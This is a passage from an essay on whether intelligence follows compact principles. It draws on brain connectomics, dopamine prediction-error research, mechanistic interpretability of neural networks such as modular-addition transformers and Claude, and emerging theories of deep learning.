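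Octopuses are a better test because they solve puzzles and unscrew jars, yet their last common ancestor with vertebrates, probably something like a flatworm, lived more than 500 million years ago. *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe* (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2023) maps the connections in a small piece of the lobe that octopuses use to form long-term memories. About 1.8 million fibres bring signals into the lobe and spread them over about 22 million small cells, which converge on about 65,000 output cells. The connections between the fibres and the small cells grow stronger with use, as connections in the mammalian hippocampus do.

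The parts of other brains that learn associations, such as the mushroom body of insects and the cerebellum of mammals, also spread signals over many cells and then bring them back together. But a cell in the middle layer of a fly's mushroom body typically combines about seven inputs, so it can respond to a particular mixture of smells. Nearly every cell in the octopus's middle layer receives just one input, so it can't detect that two things happened together. Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2025) stress this contrast in *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe*. Brains with the same overall plan may therefore compute different things at the same stage.

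(Even here the independence is open to question. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* reports that cells in the octopus's memory lobe use similar genes to cells in the fly's mushroom body, and that some researchers suspect a common origin.)

Birds and mammals both behave cleverly and have a brain circuit with a similar layout, but the circuit grows differently in each and most of its excitatory cells are of different types. Octopuses also behave cleverly, and they share with birds and mammals a broad plan for learning associations and connections that strengthen with use, but not the detailed circuit. Nobody has yet shown that crows and chimpanzees use the same computation to plan, let alone that octopuses use it too.

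When a trait evolves repeatedly, the cases may share common principles or be separate solutions. Flight evolved several times, and every wing obeys the same compact laws of aerodynamics. Venom evolved about a hundred times, but venomous animals use a huge assortment of toxins with no common recipe. The shared layouts in bird and mammal brains suggest that intelligence is at least a little more like flight than venom. Maria Tosches, who studies the evolution of vertebrate brains, told Quanta Magazine that there are few ways to build an intelligent vertebrate brain, but that outside vertebrates "it's a wild west".

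### Bigger brains

Salamon and colleagues propose another test. If intelligence follows simple principles, evolution should be able to increase it by adding more of the same tissue, as engineers speed up a parallel computer by adding more circuits of the same design. If intelligence is a collection of special tricks, extra tissue should be useless until new tricks evolve. They cite evidence that brain size correlates with ability among people, among rats and across species.

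People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Michael McDaniel's 2005 review, which Salamon and colleagues rely on, found a correlation of 0.33 between brain volume and test scores. A larger review by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues in 2015 found 0.24, and a 2019 study of more than 13,000 British volunteers by Gideon Nave and colleagues found 0.19. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in scores that brain volume accounts for, which is between 4% and 11% and probably close to the lower figure.

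Comparisons between species are harder to express as one number, because it is hard to test a lemur and a gorilla on the same scale. Among primates, overall brain size predicts performance better than brain size relative to the body. But an African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, and crows match apes on many tests. Neuron counts explain some of these exceptions. An elephant has about 5.6 billion neurons in its cortex, while a person has about 16 billion. A macaw has slightly more neurons in its pallium than a macaque monkey does, although its brain is much smaller.

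This is modest evidence for a design that works better as it gets bigger. It is only modest because a mind made of learned tricks could also benefit from a bigger brain, which could hold more of them.

### How much the genome can hold

A list of the brain's connections would be enormous, but people inherit far less information than that. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four letters and so carries 2 bits. The total is

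$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 750 \text{ megabytes},$$

less than many computer games. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares this with what a full wiring list would take. Naming one neuron out of $10^{11}$ takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or about 37 bits. The brain has around $10^{14}$ connections, so the list would need $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, some 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain. Such rules can be very short. For example, a single sentence could wire up any number of neurons by telling each one to connect to its four nearest neighbours, though the result would not be a very interesting brain.

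The limit is probably well below 750 megabytes, because much human DNA seems to do nothing. A 2023 comparison of 240 mammals found that evolution had clearly preserved about 11% of the human genome. That is about 80 megabytes, only part of which concerns the brain.

Nielsen makes a bolder estimate by counting only the genetic differences between people and chimpanzees. The two genomes differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. He assumes that half of this affects the brain, which leaves 125 million bits. English text carries about 1 bit per letter, so this is equivalent to 25 million words, or about thirty King James Bibles. He says one person could never master that much text, but a group of specialists perhaps could. As Nielsen admits, the estimate has a weakness, which is that most of what makes people intelligent may lie in the DNA they share with chimpanzees. Deutsch's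 argument from ape DNA has the same weakness.

One good objection to using the genome as a limit on the complexity of the mind is that DNA does nothing without a living cell to read it, which the egg supplies. The genome therefore limits the length of the brain's description only if we already have a description of the cell. The description of the cell probably adds little that matters here, since jellyfish show little intelligence even though their cells have much the same basic machinery.

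In *Peter Robin Hiesinger*, a Brain Inspired podcast episode about his book *The Self-Assembling Brain*, the neurobiologist argues that DNA encodes a process of growth, which unfolds information using time and energy. On this view, nobody could read the brain's design off the genome without letting the brain grow. The limit on length would still hold, but the short description might be useless to a reader, like a one-line rule whose pattern nobody can predict.

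The other problem is that an adult brain contains much that was learned and was never in the genome. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, so in ten minutes one eye sends as many bits as the whole genome contains. Most of those bits are redundant, but the eye keeps sending them for a lifetime. The genome limits how complex a newborn learner can be but doesn't contain what that learner later acquires, which fits Sutton's view that only the methods of learning are simple.

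Zador thinks AI researchers underestimate how much of their behaviour animals inherit. Spiders hunt as soon as they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. The genome must therefore encode some very specific behaviours as well as general rules.

The genome's 750 megabytes could hold the Manhattan phone book many times over, so we can't infer from its size whether evolution produced a handful of principles or a very long list of tricks. The size does show that brains have a description far shorter than their wiring diagrams.

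### What complete wiring diagrams have delivered

Biologists have had a complete wiring diagram of one animal, the worm *C. elegans*, since 1986. John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner cut the worm into thousands of thin slices, photographed them with an electron microscope, and traced its 302 neurons from slice to slice. The neurons have about 7,000 connections, and the worm's genome has more than enough room to encode them all. Naming one neuron out of 302 takes about 8 bits, so listing the connections takes fewer than 60,000 bits. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023) puts the genome's capacity at up to 200 million bits.

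The diagram has been very useful. Researchers used it to work out how the worm backs away from a touch on the nose, for instance, by destroying cells one at a time and watching what the worm could no longer do. But forty years later nobody can simulate the whole animal's behaviour from its wiring. To see why, consider a standard simple model, in which the activity $v_i$ of neuron $i$ changes according to

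$$\tau_i \frac{dv_i}{dt} = -v_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\, f(v_j).$$

Here $\tau_i$ measures how slowly neuron $i$ reacts, $f$ turns a neuron's activity into its output, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. The diagram shows which strengths are not zero, but it doesn't give their values or reliably show which are positive and which are negative. If each of 7,000 connections could either excite or inhibit, there would be $2^{7000}$ possible combinations. Knowing which chemicals each neuron releases rules out most of them, but still leaves far too many.

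In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head, one after another, and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often did not travel as one would expect from the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they are not connected to.

Fruit flies have given more encouraging results. In 2024 a large consortium published the wiring of an entire adult fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation in which every neuron is the same simple unit. They set the strength of each link between neurons by counting the connections, and decided whether it excites or inhibits by the chemical the cell probably releases. When they switched on the simulated cells that taste sugar, activity spread to the cells that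 extend the fly's mouthparts. About nine in ten of the predictions they could check against experiments on real flies were correct. This is impressive for such a crude model, but the result covers short routes from sensation to movement, and the model leaves out hunger, hormones and memories.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues combined the wiring with a guess about its purpose to model 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The wiring diagram supplied the connections, but nobody knew how strong or fast they were, so the researchers estimated those values by training the model to detect motion in videos. They never showed it recordings from real neurons, but its cells behaved much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. The result fits Marr's view, because a statement of what the circuit computes supplied much of the information that the wiring lacked.

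Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked in 2017 how much neuroscientists' methods would reveal about a system that people already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in early Apple computers and, in a cheaper version, the Atari games console. Hobbyists had photographed the chip, traced its wires and simulated all roughly 3,500 of its transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall!*, as the chip's behaviours, and analysed the simulation as if it were a brain.

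Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one by one. Disabling some made no difference, disabling others stopped every game, and disabling a few stopped only one game. Each of those few helps with some small operation, such as adding two digits, that one game happens to need and another does not, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen, and for groups whose activity rose and fell together. They found many patterns, including the chip's clock signal, but nothing that would have revealed how a processor fetches and carries out instructions.

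The test is somewhat unfair because a chip differs from a brain. Losing one transistor is not much like losing a brain region, and running video games was not the chip's purpose in the sense that feeding is the purpose of much of a fly's brain. Still, the processor has a compact theory, which its designers knew before they built it, and these methods failed to find it even with perfect data. They would probably also miss a compact theory of the brain if there were one, so their failure to find one so far should hardly lower confidence that it exists.

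### Dopamine and prediction error

Neuroscientists have found at least one principle that looks like part of a theory of intelligence. Computer scientists wrote it down first. In the 1980s Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, a method for learning how much reward to expect. The learner gives each situation $s$ a value $V(s)$, its estimate of the total reward still to come. After every step it calculates an error,

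$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and changes the old estimate by a small fraction $\alpha$ of the error:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward on that step, and $\gamma$ is a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. The learner can learn from a change in its own expectations, without waiting for the final result.

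Wolfram Schultz, meanwhile, was recording from cells in monkeys' midbrains that release the chemical dopamine. The cells fired a burst when a monkey unexpectedly got a drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired the burst at the light instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, they stopped firing when it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that $\delta$ behaves the same way. The table gives the calculation for one unit of juice, with $\gamma = 1$ and a trained monkey that values the light at 1.

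| Event | $r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ | Dopamine cells |
|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst |
| Light that predicts juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Burst |
| Juice after the light | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| No juice after the light | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Pause |

The pause is the strongest evidence, because a cell that only signalled pleasure would not be expected to react when nothing happens. Sutton and Barto had worked from studies of animal learning, not dopamine recordings, so nobody had adjusted the equation to fit the cells.

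Later experiments showed that the signal causes learning and does not just accompany it. If a rat already knows that a tone means sugar, and a light then begins to come on with the tone, the rat learns little about the light. The sugar is no surprise, so $\delta$ is about zero. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine cells as the expected sugar arrived, and the rats did learn about the light.

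Researchers have since had to correct the theory in several ways, one of which made it richer. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine cells in mice do not all signal the same error, because some respond more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A cell that gives good surprises three times the weight of bad ones settles at the value $V$ where the two balance, so $3(10 - V) = V$ and $V = 7.5$. A cell with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. Together, the cells encode the spread of possible rewards as well as their average. Dabney and his colleagues at DeepMind had taken the idea from a method that improved game-playing programs.

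Other findings are harder to reconcile with the theory that dopamine signals an error in predicting reward. Dopamine often rises slowly as an animal approaches a reward, and many dopamine cells also respond to movement or position. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine helps animals look back from a reward to find its cause, and described experiments in which this idea predicted the signals better than the older theory did. In 2023 Luke Coddington and colleagues proposed that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns and does not carry the error. Defenders of the older theory have shown that it can explain many of these results if they assume that the animal divides up its situation in a suitable way. That assumption may well be true, but it gives the theory more freedom to fit the results, so its supporters should use it sparingly.

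The original match has held up in its main outline, and it is a good example of a compact theory. Two short equations describe the activity of cells in monkeys, rats and mice, and they predicted the results of experiments not yet done. But they cover only how animals learn what to expect. They assume that the animal has already divided the world into situations, and how it does that is a large part of what a theory of intelligence must explain.

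### The missing level

Prediction error belongs to the level between single neurons and everyday psychology, where Yudkowsky and Soares think most explanations are still missing. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they sketch such an explanation for why the amnesiac tells the same joke every morning. Some neurons would correspond to his wish to spread joy, and others to his wish to seem clever. Others would generate things to say when the nurse comes in, and a painting on the wall would remind him of a joke about sailboats. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the true explanation to sound exactly like this, but they think it would trace his decision to tell the joke in similar steps.

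A repeated joke is poor evidence by itself, because any mechanism that starts in the same state and receives the same input will do the same thing again, even if it is only a long list of jokes. It is much stronger evidence that the patient repeats the joke despite small changes. The nurse may come in a minute later, and the patient's neurons are never all in the same state on two different mornings. If a vast number of different states lead to the same joke, most of the detail in the neurons makes no difference to the result, and a much coarser description could predict it.

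The example of the mother supports the same conclusion, since she predicts her child without knowing about his neurons. But what she knows may be thousands of separate facts about one person, which she learned with a brain much like his and which would help her little in predicting a stranger. The equation for prediction error applies to animals its inventors never saw, and no one has found an equally general account of why a man tells a joke.

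## Trained neural networks taken apart

People who study trained neural networks can record everything a network does with an input, change any part and run it again. Neuroscientists cannot measure every connection in a person's brain, or rerun the same morning with one neuron switched off. If a learned skill has an explanation that people can follow, a network is the best place to look for it, and researchers have found one for at least one small skill.

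### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to add modulo 113. In this kind of arithmetic the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. The network was a transformer, the design used in today's language models, with only about 227,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, without giving it a method for adding, and tested it on the rest.

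The method the network learned is easiest to see on a clock, where the count restarts after 12. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, so 9 + 5 gives 2.

The network represents each number as a point on a circle. On a clock, the cosine of the angle says how far up the point is, and the sine says how far to the right. Two identities from school trigonometry turn the points for $a$ and $b$ into the point for their sum:

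$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a \sin b, \qquad \sin(a+b) = \sin a\cos b + \cos a\sin b.$$

The two coordinates, up and to the right, are 0 and −1 for 9 o'clock and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5 o'clock. Combining them with the identities gives 0.5 up and 0.87 to the right, which is the position of 2 o'clock.

The network then gives every possible answer a score, which is higher the closer that answer's point is to the point for the sum. With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would barely beat its neighbours, which would score 0.998 to its 1. The network therefore uses five circles and arranges the numbers differently on each. The score of an answer $c$ is approximately

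$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right), \qquad k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52,$$

where $k$ is the number of places between one number and the next on that circle, and $\alpha_k$ is how much the circle counts. Suppose all five count equally, so that the right answer scores 5. An answer that is wrong by 8 still does very well on the first circle, because $8 \times 14 = 112$ places is one short of a full turn. But it scores −0.99 on the second circle, and only about 1.4 altogether.

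### Removing parts to test the explanation

Nanda and colleagues found the circles by analyzing the network's weights with a Fourier transform, Marr's example of a computation with a clean theory. But patterns found in a system can have little to do with how it works, as Jonas and Kording showed with their microprocessor. So Nanda and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the network to see what happened.

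When the researchers deleted any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, its error rose sharply. When they kept only those five, the error fell by 70%, so the parts their explanation left out had been making the network slightly worse. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer with short trigonometric formulas, which raised the error by 3% and caused no extra wrong answers. They then blocked the ten signals, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, through which the neurons affect the answer. This raised the error from almost nothing to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

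With five frequencies and five values of $\alpha_k$, the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each possible sum. Few explanations in psychology or neuroscience account for close to that much of the variation in their data.

The network memorised the sums in its training data before it learned the formula, and at first it failed on nearly all other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it fairly suddenly began to get the others right, an effect known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues checked how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, and found that the circles had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400, alongside the memorised answers. The training procedure penalised large weights, and the circles needed smaller weights than the memorised list did, so the list eventually faded.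 Without this penalty or something like it, the network never learned to generalise.

So a network can begin by memorizing individual cases and later replace them with a short rule. This is encouraging for people who expect intelligence to have principles, but modular addition is an easy example. Mathematicians already had a short theory of it, so there was certainly a rule to find. The search for circuits, which is intractable in the worst case, was also manageable here, although it took a lot of manual work.

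### The clock and the pizza

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that another network may solve the same problem differently. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied the strength of attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input. With strong attention, the networks mostly added angles, as Nanda's had. With weak attention, they mostly used a procedure Zhong and colleagues named Pizza.

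A Pizza network takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies halfway from the centre towards 7. The midpoint of 11 and 3, which also add up to 2, lies halfway from the centre towards 1. Both are on the line from 1 to 7, and so is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2. Each answer has its own line through the centre, and the lines cut the clock face into slices. The network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint.

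The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. In general, the score for an answer is

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The first factor is zero for opposite numbers and does not appear in the Clock formula. This gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell which procedure a network was using. In one network with weak attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, while the Clock formula explained 75%. The network made up for the weakness by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. With one circle it got 33% of the sums right, and with three it got 91%.

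Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict test, only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task had arranged their numbers in circles, and only around a tenth of networks with two to four layers had. Some networks had instead arranged them along a line or a complicated curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

If such a simple task has this many solutions, then finding one network's method may teach us little about any other network, let alone about intelligence. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two ways to carry out one abstract algorithm, just as two programs may sort a list by the same method with different code.

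Their algorithm is a loose form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose an unknown number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. The exact theorem cannot split up 113 because it is prime, but the networks do something similar with approximate lists. On the circle with frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart are neighbours, so a neuron that responds most strongly to 40 responds almost as strongly to 32 and 48. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other sets of numbers, and the answer is where the sets overlap.

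One could suspect that a description loose enough to cover every network explains none of them. But this one makes a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks $m$ frequencies at random, then the right answer has at least an even chance of beating every other answer by a fraction $\delta$ of its own score as long as

$$m > \frac{2 \ln n}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

where $n$ is the number at which the count returns to 0. For a margin of 10%, four frequencies are enough when $n$ is 113, and twelve are enough when $n$ is a million. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on a wide range of values of $n$ and found that the number of frequencies did grow about this slowly. They could also replace the neurons with sine waves in networks of up to four layers, usually without losing accuracy.

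The simplest networks learn about $n/2$ frequencies, far more than they need, but networks that have an extra layer or can adjust how they represent the numbers learn only a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why. They point out that mathematicians have understood this kind of arithmetic for some 1,500 years, so if researchers can't fully explain a network that does it, they probably need better tools.

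The case for one algorithm looks fairly strong for networks that use waves of some kind. If they do share one, researchers can find several procedures at one level of description and a single principle at a higher one. The variety that Zhong and colleagues found therefore doesn't by itself count against general principles.

### Tracing a language model's steps

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the addition network as a part of AI that people already understand. They also cite language models' occasional claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, which researchers traced to the models treating the numbers as dates. But they admit that nobody can answer much harder questions, such as why a language model makes a particular chess move. They add that in the 1980s, when researchers could print out all of a network's weights and study them on paper,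 nobody argued that there was nothing in the network to understand.

The most detailed attempt so far to take apart a commercial model is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Anthropic studied the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a second model that imitates the first but has 30 million "features" in place of neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, the researchers diagrammed which features affected which others, then tested the diagram by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

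In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". That answer would be very unlikely if the model had only memorised that sentences about Dallas and capitals end in "Austin", although the diagram also showed a shortcut of that kind.

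The model planned some of its rhymes in advance, although the researchers had expected it to improvise them at the end of a line. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features changed the line's last word. The researchers found such plans in about half the poems they examined. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, also highlights the finding that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. At least some of what the model learned is therefore general rather than specific to one language.

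Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even there they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The second model doesn't imitate the first perfectly, and the diagrams take the attention patterns as given without explaining them. Nanda's team could check their formula on every sum the addition network could be given, but nobody can check an account of a language model on every possible prompt, and an account of the Dallas prompt may not apply to another prompt.

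### A shared workspace

In July 2026 Anthropic published a finding about how such models are organised, which starts from a theory of the brain called global workspace theory. According to this theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes that cannot use each other's results. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it, and this is the information that people can report and reason about.

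Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude. A language model processes text in a series of layers and picks its next word after the last one. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activity there affects the activity at the end, now and later in the text, and took the average over a thousand prompts:

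$$J_\ell = \mathbf{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ and $h_{\text{final}}$ the activity at the last layer. They could use this average to translate the activity at any layer into a ranked list of words that such activity tends to make the model say at some point, whether or not the model says them this time.

Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the answer matching the new pattern 70% of the time. When another model, Claude Opus 4.5, was given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7,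 the numbers 21, 42 and 49 ranked first in turn in successive layers.

The model can also use the same pattern to answer different questions. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the basic swap succeeded 76 times and a double-strength swap 101 times. Swapping worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

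Much of what the model does bypasses the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When they suppressed the workspace almost entirely, the model could still judge the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before, but it failed nearly all the questions that required an unstated intermediate step. It did much better on arithmetic problems if it could write out its working. The workspace holds about 25 words at a time and accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

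Gurnee and colleagues searched for patterns that make the model output words, so it makes sense that those patterns affect its output. The finding that the model also reasons with them, and uses one pattern for many tasks, did not follow from how the patterns were defined. The resemblance to the brain is only partial. The researchers did not show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised processes, and information passes through the layers once for each word, without the feedback loops that the theory describes in brains. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

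Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain's workspace, discuss the finding in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary that Anthropic invited. They exchanged several rounds of questions with the researchers beforehand, and Anthropic changed its report partly in response. This probably improved the work, but it also makes them less independent judges. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reports reproducing a small example on a model that anyone can download, so outsiders can at least check the method.

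The workspace is more relevant to a theory of intelligence than the circuits for Dallas or rhymes because it concerns how a model uses facts in general. Fodor could not see how a mind makes everything it knows available for any decision. In Claude, part of the answer seems to be that facts in the workspace are in a format that many processes can use. This doesn't explain how the model picks the relevant fact from the millions it has stored, which was the harder half of Fodor's problem.

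### Whether anyone can explain a whole model

Researchers disagree about how much such work can explain. Some pursue ambitious interpretability, which means seeking a complete account of how a network works, like the one for modular addition. Others pursue pragmatic interpretability, accepting partial explanations and judging them by whether they help with a practical task, such as detecting that a model is lying. Neel Nanda, who led the addition study, now leads a team at Google DeepMind that announced in December 2025 that it had moved from the ambitious programme to the pragmatic one.

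Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious aim in the same month. His group had trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, and found small circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the matching quotation mark. These models are much easier to understand, but they cost far more to train to the same ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is also optimistic. In April 2025 he hoped for something like a brain scanner for AI within five to ten years. He points out that networks can predict the structure of proteins without giving biologists any insight, and thinks interpretability could help recover what the networks have learned. Biologists might then be able to get from AlphaFold the theory they failed to find themselves.

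Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of work on mechanistic interpretability have produced no real insight into how AI behaves because the whole programme rests on a mistake. They think complex systems don't reduce to simple mechanisms that people can follow. They could cite Google DeepMind, which had just given lower priority to the programme's leading method after simpler methods turned out to be better at spotting harmful requests. That method, the sparse autoencoder, splits a network's activity into features.

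"No insight" seems too strong even for May 2025, since the California experiment had already shown how a model reaches an answer. But that experiment is weak counterevidence, because its method works on a quarter of the prompts its inventors chose. The argument about complex systems is more interesting, but it proves less than it seems to. Nobody can track the more than $10^{22}$ molecules constantly colliding in a litre of air, yet a one-line law relates the air's pressure to its temperature. Weather, which arises in the same air, has no such law. So a system's complexity doesn't determine whether it has simple laws at a larger scale.

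Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reply along these lines in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They agree that the obstacle is complexity, since nothing about a network's training is hidden, but they think the complexity conceals regularities. They also think a theory should leave out most of the detail, as a map must to be useful. Hendrycks may not object. In 2023 he and his colleagues proposed studying networks from the top down, by looking for large patterns of activity that correspond to ideas such as honesty. He therefore seems to accept that networks have regularities people can understand, and to doubt only that starting from small parts is the way to find them.

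A complete explanation of a language model would be very long even if a compact theory of intelligence exists. A model that can name all fifty US state capitals has to store fifty separate facts, and no principle will shorten the list by much. Failure to explain everything in the model would therefore be weak evidence against a compact theory. A better test would be to try to explain only how the model combines its stored facts.

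### One network and intelligence in general

Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology, and the theory they hope for to physics. Researchers who take a finished network apart are like anatomists with one animal, who can learn how it works without learning why animals of that kind exist. Nanda's formula, for example, describes how a network adds but not why training produces circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains the circles by a kind of lottery, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies an advantage that training then increases. This is closer to a general principle because it concerns what a type of network will learn, before anyone has trained one. So far, however, it covers only two-layer networks trained on a single task.

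An explanation of one network becomes evidence about intelligence when it also works for networks that researchers didn't study to find it. McCracken and colleagues have proposed a way to test one explanation like this. They conjecture that networks will use the same approach for every operation in a large mathematical family that includes modular addition and reordering lists. Other researchers had already found that networks trained on reorderings contain circuits much like those for modular addition, but McCracken and colleagues have not yet tested the cases between these two. Gurnee and colleagues repeated their main results on three Claude models, but the same company built all three in much the same way.

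Researchers could completely explain a thousand networks and still have no principle of intelligence, if each network used an unrelated procedure. They might also find a principle without completely explaining any network, as Carnot found the limit on the efficiency of steam engines without explaining every detail of any particular engine.

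## Regular laws and shared structure across trained networks

Some researchers train many neural networks, measure how they behave, and look for laws that hold for all of them, without taking any of them apart. Engineers compared steam engines in a similar way before Carnot. In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that this work is growing into a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. The theory would predict how a network changes during training, what representations it forms and how well it performs in the end. It would describe averages and ignore individual weights, as the physics of gases ignores individual molecules.

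### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence. The simplest is that researchers can already solve some stripped-down networks exactly. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Such a network can learn nothing more complicated than a straight-line relationship, but its training still resembles ordinary training in several ways. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, with suitable data and starting weights, it learns each pattern in the data separately. If a pattern has strength $s$ in the data, and a two-layer network has so far learned it to strength $a$, then

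$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a),$$

with time in suitable units. While $a$ is tiny it hardly grows. Then it rises quickly and levels off at $s$. A pattern twice as strong takes about half as long to learn, so the network picks up strong patterns first. Ordinary networks also often learn simple rules before complicated ones.

Imagining infinitely many neurons in each layer can also make networks easier to analyse. Physicists similarly derive the gas law for an infinite number of molecules, and it still works for the air in a tyre. How an infinitely wide network learns depends on how much the designer shrinks the last layer's weights as the width grows. If they shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$, each weight hardly changes during training. These many tiny changes together improve the output, but the network's representations stay as they were at the start. If the last layer's weights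 shrink in proportion to $1/\text{width}$, the weights have to change more, and the network forms new representations. Networks of ordinary size can behave in either way, so many theorists regard them as rough approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues say this idea would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that nobody could get by other means.

They also cite simple laws that researchers found by measurement. Training reduces a network's error in steps, whose size depends on a number $\eta$, the learning rate. Suppose that the error near its minimum is $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum and $h$, the sharpness, measures how strongly the curve bends. One step takes $x$ to

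$$(1-\eta h)\,x.$$

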